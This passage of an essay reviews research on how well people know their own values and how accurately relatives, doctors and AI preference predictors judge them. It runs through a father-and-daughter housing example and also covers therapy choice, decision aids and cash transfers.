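The conditions favoured self-knowledge. The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and asked them about it soon afterwards. About half of those choosing homes also relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, although excluding these people lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the features. Between a third and a half identified their method correctly, compared with the one in six expected from guessing.

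People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained the differences. Questionnaires about how much insight people thought they had into themselves didn't predict how accurate they were. As with Bulstrode, how sure people sound is a poor guide to how well they know themselves.

A study of school choice is less encouraging. In Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, people chose repeatedly between imaginary high schools that differed in graduation rate, test results, parents' ratings and other features, then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each. In the first of the four studies, with 191 people, the average correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.52. The method itself introduces some error, so even simulated people with perfect knowledge of their own weights scored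 only 0.79. Across the four studies, the averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and parents of high-school children did no better than other people.

Part of the difference between the two papers comes from what they measured. Morris and colleagues tested whether the features each person said mattered most to her were the ones that did. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on each feature, testing whether those who claimed to give it more weight than others claimed to did give it more. A mother can know that she cares more about graduation rates than about test results, yet have little idea whether graduation rates made up 20% or 40% of her decision. She also had only 14 choices to judge from, and they involved figures that most people don't think about every day.

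People's statements still predicted their choices fairly well. In all four studies, the stated and actual weights favoured the same school in about four choices out of five, though some of that agreement was probably because one school was better than the others. Carlson, Yu and Crockett report in a poster that people's judgements about their own preferences accurately reflected their choices, even when made beforehand, both for personal choices and for those affecting other people.

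Cash and Oppenheimer infer that parents who don't know how much weight they give each feature of a school will look for the wrong information and choose worse schools. That may be right, but a mismatch between what parents say and what they choose doesn't show which is closer to their values. Suppose a father says that a mixed school matters a great deal to him but keeps choosing the one with the best test results. He may be wrong about what he cares about, or he may care about a mixed school and have been distracted by impressive scores. A helper who went only by his choices could easily miss something he values.

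These two experiments come closest to testing whether people know what matters to them, but they measured preferences, such as how much weight someone gives to a big kitchen when choosing between two hypothetical homes. That preference may reflect a value, like having the family round on Sundays, but neither team asked about the values behind people's preferences.

### Answers that people never gave

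Some research suggests that people may not notice when somebody changes what they have said, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In 3 of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. They did not notice at the time in 87% of these cases, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

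Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, repeated the faces experiment with a more serious subject, moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Half the people rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of e-mail. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden strip of paper had come away, reversing the meaning of two statements they had rated. Someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared strongly in favour of it.

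People missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of their two. Independent raters, who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers, agreed that 53% of the participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. People missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had marked the very end of the scale. Those who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing.

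Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the trick in Argentina around the time of the 2015 presidential election. In Buenos Aires, 56 people filled in a political questionnaire, and researchers who were magicians secretly switched it for an altered one. People missed 60% of the altered answers they discussed. The researchers then told them that their answers matched the candidate they opposed. None of them changed how they meant to vote. Some said the questionnaire hadn't touched on what they really believed.

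Another 3,106 people completed an online version, in which the computer moved some answers just across the middle of the scale. They left 55% of the altered answers uncorrected. But only 5% of them changed their voting intention after being told that they sided with the other candidate, compared with 3.9% in a control group with unaltered answers. That difference is small enough that it could easily be chance. In an earlier Swedish experiment, the same trick had changed people's votes.

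In the Argentine study, the more strongly people agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more often they corrected an altered answer to it. Government supporters were especially likely to correct altered answers about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, and opposition supporters those about corruption. These were the issues each side cared about most. Even among people who corrected neither of their two altered answers, 60% were less confident in those answers than in their real ones.

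These experiments test people's memory for their opinions, and how much they trust what is written on a sheet of paper, more directly than they test knowledge of values. Someone who ticks a box about surveillance in a park may never have made plans based on that opinion or worried about the issue. When an opinion was central to someone's politics, the trick worked less well, and votes didn't change to match the altered answers. This is consistent with the idea that people know what they care about and make up many of their other opinions as they go along, but it doesn't prove it.

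The experiments suggest that helpers still need to be careful about how they ask. One answer on a form is weak evidence of a value, and asking the person to explain it is a poor check, because people can explain answers they never gave. If the daughter tells her father that he has always said he would move eventually, he may agree and give her reasons, even if he never said it. He may even begin to like the idea. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people sometimes come to prefer an option that an experimenter secretly swapped for the one they chose.

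She would do better to bring the subject up on different days, in different words, and see what stays the same. Nobody in these experiments did that for long. In the Argentine control group, people who saw their own unaltered answers again minutes later wanted to change only about 7% of them. Values are supposed to last for years, and this result gives little evidence of whether people would have given the same answers five years later.

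### Predicting one's own feelings

People's predictions of how they will feel, which psychologists call affective forecasts, go wrong in fairly regular ways. People overestimate how unhappy they will be after failing a test, missing a promotion or becoming disabled, and how happy they will be after winning a prize, starting a romance or taking revenge. They seem to make these errors mainly because they imagine the event inaccurately.

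In 2009 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tried a different method, asking someone who had already had the experience. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes the experiment, in which female students went on five-minute speed dates, each with one of eight men. Beforehand, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date. Some had read the man's profile and seen his photograph, while others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. After the women made their predictions, the researchers gave them the other piece of information, so that they all went into the date knowing the same things. Predictions based on another woman's report were off by half as much as those based on the profile and photograph. Only 25 women made these predictions, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

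In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story, expecting a peer to use it to sort them into one of three personality types. All of them were then told that they were the worst type, someone who gives up beliefs to be content. Knowing how one other student had felt about this verdict reduced the error in students' predictions of their own feelings by 63%, compared with reading full descriptions of the types.

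Hardly anyone believes that this works. Three-quarters of the women thought the profile and photograph would have served them better.

Bownds (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, quotes the limits that Gilbert and colleagues put on their finding. Another person's report predicts how someone will react better than their own imagination does when people react similarly and imagine the event badly, and worse when the opposite is true. Gilbert and colleagues say there is no way to know which case is more common in everyday life. Most people react alike to an insult or a pleasant five minutes, but they probably differ much more over whether they could bear to live without a garden.

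These experiments don't show that other people know us better than we know ourselves. The strangers helped to predict how much each woman would enjoy her date because they had already met the man, though they knew nothing about her. She lacked that experience, and Mill could have predicted that this would limit her judgment. To check the predictions, the researchers asked each woman how much she had enjoyed the date and took her word for how she felt at the time.

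So the finding doesn't help the daughter much if she only thinks her father would be happy in the ground-floor flat, because she has never lived in one at his age. A neighbour who gave up a similar house a year ago would be a better source, and preferably several neighbours, including any who moved back. Her father should ask them himself, because he can ask about what matters to him, such as whether anyone minds if he keeps his tools in the hall.

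### Ends, means and the ground-floor flat

The daughter has good reason to start from her father's own account of what he cares about, but she should trust it more about the order of his priorities than about the exact trade-offs. For example, if he says that having his own front door matters more to him than being near the shops, he is probably right. But if he says he would give up any amount of comfort for his own front door, she might take him to see a few real flats and notice which ones he likes. If he keeps admiring the warm ones with a shared entrance, she can talk that over with him, but she shouldn't treat it as settling the matter against what he said.

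His predictions deserve less trust. "I'd be miserable in a flat" is partly a forecast about a life he has never lived, even though it sounds like a statement about his values. She can question the forecast as freely as his claim that he won't fall, and the month's trial in a rented flat would test it better than an argument. If he means that he would be ashamed to give up the house, he is describing a feeling he already has, and she has much less reason to doubt him.

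How much the father's bad forecast should count against him depends partly on which theory of well-being is true. If his daughter were a hedonist, and three people who had left their own homes told her that they had dreaded the move but were now perfectly content, she would have a strong reason to think that he would be better off moving. On Tiberius's theory, she would also need to know whether those people still run their own lives.

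## Studies of how well others judge a person's values

The father knows his own values imperfectly, but if his daughter doesn't go by what he says, she has to go by what she, a doctor or an official thinks he cares about, which may also be wrong. Researchers have tested how accurate these judgments are, usually by asking two people the same questions about one of them and comparing the answers.

### Friends and relatives

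*Human values and subjective well-being* (Dobewall, 2013) reports that some psychologists doubted anyone could judge another person's values, because values may be too private and a single act can express several of them. For example, a man who cooks for his neighbours every Friday may do it because he is fond of them, to keep up his mother's custom, or to win praise.

Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, compared people's ratings of their own values with ratings by others who knew them well, using two Estonian samples of about 100 people each. One questionnaire contained short portraits of imaginary people, such as someone who likes to be free to plan and not depend on others, or someone who avoids anything that might endanger their safety. Raters judged how much each portrait resembled the person being rated.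 The researchers combined the answers into four broad values, such as openness to change, and found a typical correlation of 0.47 between people's ratings of themselves and the other person's ratings. The correlation was 0.50 on a second questionnaire, designed for Estonians, and 0.51 for personality traits.

If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.50 means that a friend and the person being rated will agree two times out of three on whether that person cares about something more or less than most people do, compared with one time in two by guessing. Some of the disagreement comes from the imprecision of short questionnaires. Dobewall and colleagues estimate that without measurement error the correlations would be above 0.65, which would mean agreement nearly three times out of four.

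But the daughter needs to know how much safety her father would give up for independence, and these correlations don't measure that. They compare people with one another, so a high correlation could mean only that she knows he cares about independence more than most men do. They also don't reveal mistakes that all relatives share. If every daughter in Estonia overrated her father's concern for safety by a full point, the correlation would be the same.

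Researchers also have to treat a man's own rating of his values as the right answer, because they lack a good independent measure of what he cares about. A relative's rating can therefore never score as more accurate than his own. If he has told his family for forty years that he wants nothing for himself, and they all mistakenly believe it, researchers will score their shared mistake as accurate.

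Agreement is lower for more specific values. Skimina and Cieciuch (2018), in *Value structure and priorities*, asked 422 Poles, mostly pairs of friends, spouses or partners, to rate themselves and each other on 19 values. The correlations averaged 0.35. They ranged from 0.17 for protecting one's public image to 0.53 for pleasure. For the two values that matter most in the father's case, the correlation was 0.31 for freedom to decide what one does and 0.41 for personal safety. (The difference between those two is small enough to be chance.)

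As a group, the Polish raters put the values in almost the same order as the people they were rating. The five values that people ranked highest for themselves were also the five that their partners ranked highest for them, and the same was true of the lowest five. Somebody who knew only what Poles in general care about could have done that too. The raters consistently thought the other person cared more about achievement, wealth and power, and less about tolerance and nature, than that person claimed to. This may be because people flattered themselves when rating their own values.

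Helpers who don't know the person probably make larger errors of this kind. Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues (2018), in *The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased*, studied 1,763 people in Brazil, Germany and Britain. People underestimated how much their compatriots cared about the values most people put first, such as kindness and fairness, and overestimated how much they cared about less popular ones, such as power. In the first of the four studies, 210 German students rated the importance of power to themselves at 2.9 out of 6 and to their country at 4.9. They thought their families were much more like them than their country was. An official who assumes that most claimants care mainly about their own gain may be making the same mistake.

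### Relatives choosing treatment

When a patient can't speak, hospitals ask a surrogate, often a relative, to choose the treatment the patient would have chosen. This standard is called substituted judgment. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviews 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary medical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The studies covered 151 situations and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the job, or if the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

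How impressive 68% is depends on how much the patients' wishes differed. If half of them wanted a treatment, random guesses would be right half the time, so 68% would clearly show that the surrogates knew something. If 70% of them wanted it, a surrogate who knew nothing about the patient could score 70% by always saying yes. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls surrogates no more reliable than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the review unless "chance" takes into account how common each answer is.

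It's also unreasonable to expect others to predict a patient's wishes perfectly, since even the patient's own answer from two years ago would sometimes be wrong about what he wants today. The same article cites another review, which found that most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stay stable but that about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably.

Guessing a treatment choice is also harder than knowing a value. The daughter might be right that her father prizes independence and still not know whether he would accept a feeding tube for three months, because even he would have to work that out. This may be why earlier conversations helped so little. Someone who has heard her father say he never wants to be "kept going by machines" doesn't know whether he meant to rule out two weeks on a ventilator.

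Hara, Ajitomi and colleagues (2026) asked about values directly in *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*. At a hospital in Iwaki, 218 patients said which of 14 things were important to them. Then 324 people the patients had named to speak for them, mostly their children and husbands, predicted the patients' answers. The table gives some of the results.

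| Important to the patient | Patients who said so | Relatives and friends who predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence in daily activities | 88% | 65% |
| Not being a burden to family | 74% | 52% |
| Fulfilling social roles | 50% | 36% |
| Freedom from pain and suffering | 70% | 74% |
| Being treated with dignity and respect | 44% | 59% |
| Living longer | 37% | 52% |

The families were about right on pain. They underestimated how much the patients cared about independence and overestimated how much they cared about living longer, the two things the father and daughter are arguing about. They also missed how many patients worried about being a burden. A daughter whose father keeps turning down help may think he is being stubborn when he is trying not to burden her.

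Hara and colleagues also asked the relatives what treatment they themselves would want for the patient, and 55% wanted treatment to continue until they were satisfied, compared with 30% of patients. So the relatives' predictions about the patient's values leaned in the same direction as their own wishes. Perhaps they mistook their own hope of keeping the patient alive for one of the patient's values, but the researchers couldn't tell because they didn't ask the relatives about their own values.

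Agreement within individual patient-family pairs was poor. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.32 across the 20 questions, including those about treatment, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement may come from the method. When a patient had named several people, the researchers counted the family as saying yes if any one of them did. They had also written the questionnaire themselves and hadn't tested its reliability. Families who said they had talked about these subjects disagreed with the patient on a median of 6 of the 20 questions, compared with 7 for those who hadn't. Conversation may have helped a little, or families who understand each other may find it easier to talk.

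### Helpers who choose by their own ideals

A helper can also know what someone wants and choose something else. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) ran an experiment in which some participants, called Choice Architects, decided which payments another participant could choose between, such as a small sum soon or a larger one later. The Choice Architects often removed the smaller, earlier payments, though they could have given advice instead, and believed this was good for the other person.

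Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the helpers acted as if they wanted other people's choices to match their own aspirations. The helpers removed impatient options even when all the payments were delayed, so a wish to protect people from the temptation of immediate money does not explain those removals. They also did not remove the options that they wished they could resist themselves. Their choices in the laboratory predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies.

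In the experiment in *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), helpers who were told what the other person preferred gave that preference about as much weight as their own when deciding which option to impose. Helpers were also more likely to impose an option if it carried no risk, and not simply because they would have picked it for themselves.

These were decisions about strangers' money, so daughters may not behave the same way. People who know each other well may project less, at least when they only have to describe each other. Among the Polish pairs, Skimina and Cieciuch found that people's ratings of their own values correlated only weakly with their ratings of the other person's (at most 0.22), and the pairs were in fact about that similar. Allowing for this similarity made almost no difference to the results. The daughter may therefore describe her father quite fairly to a friend, and bring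 in her own ideals only when she has to decide about the stairs. If so, learning more about his values won't be enough to correct her. She should ask herself whether she would still favour the ground-floor flat, which is the option without risk, if the risks were equal.

### Doctors and disability

*Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, by Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, surveyed 714 practising American doctors. Of these, 82.4% said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people, and only 40.7% were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care.

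The sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for a 1999 paper. Just over half of those with serious and lasting disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, though most outsiders would have expected them to be miserable. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox.

The two results could both be true. Half of a group can have good lives even if the group does worse on average, and a doctor might say that disabled people's lives are worse because she is thinking of barriers such as stairs without ramps and employers who don't call back. The danger is that she may apply the average to an individual patient and conclude that treatment has less to offer him, or that he can't mean it when he says he is content.

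The doctor could reply that contented people may have learned to expect little, as Sumner thought the hopeless beggar had. That does happen, and it is a reason to ask further questions. Someone who gave up climbing after an accident and now cares about his choir has different values from before, but someone who has stopped mentioning a job because no employer would see him may still want one badly. The reply makes the patient's report less certain without improving the doctor's own judgment, which may also be wrong because people tend to overestimate how unhappy they would be if they became disabled.

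Her error could lead her to agree with people as well as overrule them. Mr. R., the paralysed rider, asked his doctors to disconnect his ventilator a few days after his accident. A doctor who assumed that such a life isn't worth living might agree at once, and not think to tell him how other people on ventilators describe their lives. She would be doing what he asked, but partly because his request matched her own opinion.

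### Predicting what patients would choose

Since surrogates are often wrong, some bioethicists have looked for another way to find out what an unconscious patient would want. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the idea of a statistical patient preference predictor goes back to 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler made a formal proposal in 2014. Researchers would ask many people what treatment they would want in various situations, and record their age, education, religion and so on. When a patient couldn't speak, the predictor would use the answers of similar people to estimate what he would want.

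Critics objected that this treats the patient as a typical member of his group. In 2024 the bioethicist Brian Earp and others responded with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They proposed taking a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text, and training it further on material by or about the patient. This material might include his emails, health records and questionnaire answers. The model would then predict how he would have answered.

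*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a first test of a related method, which used other kinds of machine learning. Its developers tried to predict from survey data whether each of 1,811 people in Switzerland would want to be resuscitated if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, a second used facts likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%.

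That is barely above the 68% in the review of surrogates, and the two figures come from different people and different questions. The comparison within the Swiss sample is more informative, because all three models predicted people's answers better than their own partners did. The models did this with demographic facts, and only for one question. Couples may seldom discuss resuscitation, and the result doesn't show that a model could predict what else a person cares about. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) points out that two of the models' developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised Earp's proposal.

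Two tests of the language model GPT-4 found similar or better accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed the model 28 choices between cancer treatments made by each of 50 patients, then had it predict 20 more. It was right about 70% of the time, but when it had seen only five choices, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* tested the model on decisions about offers of a kidney for transplant. The model was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient and 80% after seeing five.

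The patients in both tests were synthetic. The researchers generated their choices from a statistical summary of real patients' answers, and real people's choices may be less regular. No relatives attempted the same predictions, so the tests can't show that the model would predict better than a relative. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

### Averages and individuals

A predictor can score well without knowing much about the individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested language models meant to answer as particular people would. On a scale from 0 to 1, their accuracy was 0.748 with rich information about each person and 0.746 with only demographic facts. Random answers scored 0.629. The rich information helped the models somewhat in telling people apart, but their predictions still varied less than people's answers did.

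*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. A language model predicted the average answer to each question well, with a correlation of 0.77 across 133 questions, but did badly at predicting how each person's answer differed from the average. In all four datasets, a simple baseline was slightly more accurate than the language model.

Mill's complaint about outsiders' generalisations applies here too, even when they are accurate. A model that predicts averages would work well for the father if he wanted what most men of eighty want. But if he were one of the minority who would rather live longer than stay independent, it would probably mispredict his wishes, and the family would have no warning of the error.

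Researchers have also used language models to infer people's values from their own words. For *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model read people's casual conversations with a chatbot and rated 19 of their values on a six-point scale. Its ratings matched the person's own 30% of the time and were within one point 64% of the time. Random ratings would do so about 17% and 44% of the time. When people compared a chart of the model's ratings with one of their own questionnaire answers, without knowing which was which, 75% thought the chart of their own answers represented them better. The model had particular trouble with values that had never come up in conversation.

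*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and Foong, 2025) reports a higher figure. In the study, 15 people in Singapore trained an AI agent to speak for them about their future medical care, and their agreement with it was 86.7%. The sample is very small, and the choice blindness experiments also give some reason for caution, since people sometimes accept and defend answers they never gave. A better test would have people write down their own answers before seeing the agent's.

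Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalised predictors face a dilemma. If a patient's emails and messages contain evidence of what he would want, his family can read it themselves, with more of the context than a model would preserve. If they contain no such evidence, the model will still produce a plausible prediction, but one based at best on what other people want.

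Earp and colleagues give the example of a predictor that might report that in June 1990 a man called John emailed a friend whose father couldn't communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to be kept alive like that. Once the family have the email, they don't need the prediction, but they might never have found it among thirty years of messages. Earp and colleagues point out that a model can go through far more material than a relative can remember. A program that found the email and showed it to the family would provide most of the benefit Earp and colleagues hope for, and it would let the family judge whether John meant what he said or was only comforting his friend.

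### If the predictions were accurate

If someone built a predictor that was always right about the father, the argument from self-knowledge would be much weaker, because others could know what he cares about as well as he does. His daughter could learn it from the predictor without asking him, and perhaps more quickly.

The daughter would still be working from her father's values. The predictor would only change where she learned about them. Its authority would also come from people's own reports. As Earp and colleagues explain, researchers can't ask an incapacitated patient whether a prediction was right, so they test predictors on people who can still answer. A predictor counts as accurate only if it agrees with what those people say. If it disagreed with the father while he was awake and thinking clearly, his daughter would have reason to doubt the predictor before she doubted him.

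The argument from outsiders' errors would still partly hold. The daughter would no longer misread her father's values, but she might apply her own instead, as the informed helpers in *Knowledge and Freedom* did.

The argument from respect doesn't depend on how accurately others judge a person's values. According to Earp and colleagues, Starke and Jox think that correctly predicting a patient's preferences isn't enough, even when he is incapacitated, because respecting him means understanding his reasons for them. Earp and colleagues answer that if Grandpa wouldn't want treatment in a coma, knowing this helps even if nobody knows why. They seem right about Grandpa, since nobody can ask him and somebody has to decide. Ignoring good evidence of his wishes because it came without an explanation would be a poor way of respecting him.

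But when a patient can be asked, a surgeon who is certain he will agree to an operation still has to get his consent, because her certainty isn't his agreement. He may also not have made up his mind yet, and on the agency model of self-knowledge, only he can do that. So if the predictor forecast that the father would accept the ground-floor flat by spring, his daughter could start looking at flats, but she couldn't sign the lease for him.

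## Trials and surveys among people who receive help

A surgeon must wait for her patient's consent even if asking does him no good. Helpers will still want to know whether people do better when help follows what they want, and whether people want that kind of help. Researchers have run many trials on the first question, but most let people choose between two ways to reach a goal that nobody disputed.

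### Choosing a therapy

Someone who goes to a clinic with depression usually wants to be less depressed, and may prefer either tablets or talking to a therapist. *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (Swift, Callahan and colleagues, 2018) combined 53 studies of over 16,000 clients. People who got what they preferred did better than those who didn't, by d = 0.28, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who got her preference would do better than one who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if preferences made no difference. Those who didn't get their preference also had 1.79 times the odds of dropping out.

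Later reviews found smaller effects on symptoms. Windle and colleagues combined 29 articles in *Association of Patient Treatment Preference With Dropout and Clinical Outcomes* (2020). They found less dropout and a better relationship with the therapist when patients got the treatment they preferred, but no significant effect on depression or anxiety. Eigenhuis, van Buuren and colleagues, in *The Effects of Patient Preference on Clinical Outcome, Satisfaction and Adherence* (2024), found an effect on symptoms of d = 0.06 across 23 trials, which could easily be chance, though patients were somewhat more satisfied and more likely to keep to the treatment. The most recent review, *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes* (Johnson, Radunz and colleagues, 2025), found d = 0.17 for depression. The odds of dropping out were 1.46 times as high for people who had no choice or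 didn't get their preference. At that ratio, if 20 in 100 people drop out of a treatment they want, about 27 in 100 would drop out otherwise.

Johnson and colleagues think the reviews disagree mainly because they mix different kinds of trial. In some trials, people who refuse to be assigned a treatment at random get the one they want. These people may differ from the rest, for instance by being more determined, so Johnson and colleagues left these trials out of their averages. More often, researchers ask everyone which treatment they prefer and then assign treatments at random, so some people get their preference by chance. Because everyone is consulted, these trials can't measure the effect of being consulted. Their results may also partly reflect disappointment, since people who don't get the treatment they named may lose heart.

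In the most rigorous trials, researchers decide at random who may choose, then assign treatments at random to everyone else. This tests the effect of offering a choice but understates the effect of getting the preferred treatment, because with two treatments and an even split, about half of the people without a choice will get the one they would have picked. Johnson and colleagues found seven such trials for depression, three of which showed a benefit. The three that measured anxiety showed no benefit for it. *Patient choice in depression psychotherapy* reports another trial, in which people who could choose their therapy ended up about as depressed as people who couldn't, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of five points either way on a standard questionnaire.

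All of this evidence concerns the means of treatment rather than its goals. Researchers chose the measures of success, mostly symptom scales, but people who seek treatment for depression presumably want to score better on them. Following patients' preferences seems to improve those scores a little or not at all, but it fairly reliably keeps patients in treatment. The trials offered only treatments that clinicians already thought worth giving, so the results don't show what a helper should do when someone prefers a remedy that doesn't work.

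The trials also don't show why people preferred a particular treatment. One man may want a therapist because he dislikes tablets, and another because he has always wanted to understand his temper. Only the second preference clearly comes from a value. A trial that records "psychotherapy" for both men can't show whether following a preference matters more when it comes from a value.

### Helping patients apply their values

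Trials of decision aids come closer to testing deference about values. Cochrane's *decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions* describes these aids as pamphlets, videos or websites that explain the options and help people think about which features matter most to them. For example, a man with an enlarged prostate might read how often each treatment works and how often it causes incontinence, then rate how much he would mind each outcome.

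Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 209 trials with 107,698 participants in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). Each trial compared an aid with usual care, which might be general information or nothing. In the 21 trials that measured it, people with an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values. The reviewers call this a probable benefit because the evidence has moderate certainty. They are more confident that aids improve knowledge (by about 12 points out of 100) and nearly double the chance that someone judges the risks accurately.

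In these trials, a decision aid succeeds if the patient's choice fits what the patient cares about. This limits what the trials can show. An objectivist who thinks a patient cares about the wrong things could accept every result and still deny that the aid did the patient any good. The trials also did not compare patients who followed their own values with patients whose doctors followed some other standard. Patients in both groups could apply their own values, and one group had more help.

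The help in these trials was mostly information. *Clarifying Values*, a review of trials of exercises that ask people what matters to them, found that they reduced choices that went against people's values by only 4 percentage points. Some people hardly need these exercises. In the one prenatal screening trial that *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* found on this point, 94.2% of women with a decision aid chose in line with their values, compared with 92.7% of women without one.

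Regret would be a good check on decision aids, because it is the patient's own judgment after living with the choice. In the Cochrane review, people who had used an aid regretted their decisions about as much as people who hadn't, perhaps because few in either group had much to regret. Still, the case for decision aids rests on better-informed choices, with little evidence so far that people are happier with how those choices turn out.

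### Cash or a nutrition programme

Charities usually decide what poor families need and provide it, but they could give the families the money instead. *Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2023) compared the two approaches in Rwanda. It studied households with a malnourished child and poor households with young children or pregnant women in 248 villages. In 74 villages, Catholic Relief Services ran a programme called Gikuriro, which taught nutrition, hygiene and farming, handed out seeds and small livestock, and set up savings groups. In 100 villages, the charity GiveDirectly sent people money by mobile phone. The other 74 villages got neither until the study was over.

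McIntosh and Zeitlin randomly varied the size of the cash transfers because nobody could know beforehand exactly what Gikuriro would cost. Once its cost turned out to be about $124 per eligible household, they fitted a straight line to the cash results to estimate what a transfer costing the same amount would have achieved.

After about a year, neither Gikuriro nor cash of equal cost had improved children's growth or the variety of families' diets, though Gikuriro had been running for only eight or nine months. Consumption was about 19% lower under Gikuriro than it would have been with the cash. Households in Gikuriro's villages roughly doubled their savings, while the cash would have cut debts by 73% and increased productive assets, such as livestock and tools, by 30%.

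For a helper who doubts other people's judgment, the most interesting result is that families given cash tended to pay off debts. Gikuriro encouraged saving, but its savings groups typically paid about 5% interest a year, while loans cost from 22% to more than 60%. Nearly a third of the households had both savings and debts at the start. Such a household will usually gain more by paying off the loan, unless it needs the savings for an emergency. The families given cash seem to have known more about their finances than the programme's designers assumed.

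McIntosh and Zeitlin also tested a much larger transfer, costing $517 per household. It improved diets and slightly increased children's growth. Fewer children died, though the numbers were small (2 of 1,200, compared with 13 of 2,596 in villages without help). They didn't test an equally expensive version of Gikuriro, so this result doesn't show that cash is the better way to spend $517.

The researchers chose the main outcomes, which were consumption, diet, anaemia, children's growth and wealth. Whether cash "won" depends on how much each of these counts. Leaving aside how different households should weigh against each other, McIntosh and Zeitlin's framework comes to this:

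advantage of cash = κ₁ × (difference in outcome 1) + κ₂ × (difference in outcome 2) + …

Each κ is the weight on one outcome. Someone who puts enough weight on savings will prefer Gikuriro, and someone who cares mainly about consumption will prefer cash. In the framework, the policymaker sets the weights. A policymaker who deferred to the families would have to use their weights, but the families weren't asked for them in the study. How they spent the money is some evidence of their weights, but GiveDirectly had also given them a flyer with advice about child nutrition.

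The trial tests the effects of giving people control over resources, which means deferring to them about both their goals and how to pursue them. It is also only partly a case of helping people by their own values, because much of the help was for children under five. A charity could respect a mother's authority over her own life and still ask whether the money reaches her baby.

Deference doesn't always require giving cash. McIntosh and Zeitlin cite a study that found that poor households in remote places may prefer food, because when food is short they have nowhere to buy it. A charity that on principle sent money to households that prefer food would be following its own idea of respect rather than their preference.

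### How many patients want to decide

Some patients who can choose their treatment don't want to. Researchers usually measure this preference with the Control Preferences Scale, which offers five statements ranging from "I prefer to make the final treatment selection" to "I prefer to leave all treatment decisions to my doctor". They then combine the two statements at each end to get three groups.

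*The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded* (Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues, 2020) pools answers from 7,169 German patients and reports two large surveys of the general population. The table compares these with three smaller groups, from *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (71 kidney patients), *Patients' preferences in therapeutic decision-making in digestive oncology* and *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting in Jordan* (200 patients).

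| People asked | Decide themselves | Share the decision | Leave it to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| German men with prostate cancer | 32% | 62% | 6% |
| Germans over 64 at a routine check-up | 46% | 30% | 24% |
| Americans imagining that they had cancer | 44% | 48% | 8% |
| Kidney transplant patients | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| Digestive cancer patients at one centre | 8% | 43% | 49% |
| Advanced cancer patients in Jordan (doctor or family) | 24.5% | 35% | 40.5% |

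Sorting people into three groups obscures how few hold the extreme views. Among the German prostate patients, only 2.4% wanted to make the choice without any mention of the doctor's opinion, and only 0.7% wanted to leave everything to the doctor. Nearly all of the "active" patients wanted to decide after seriously considering what the doctor thought, much as Mill recommended.

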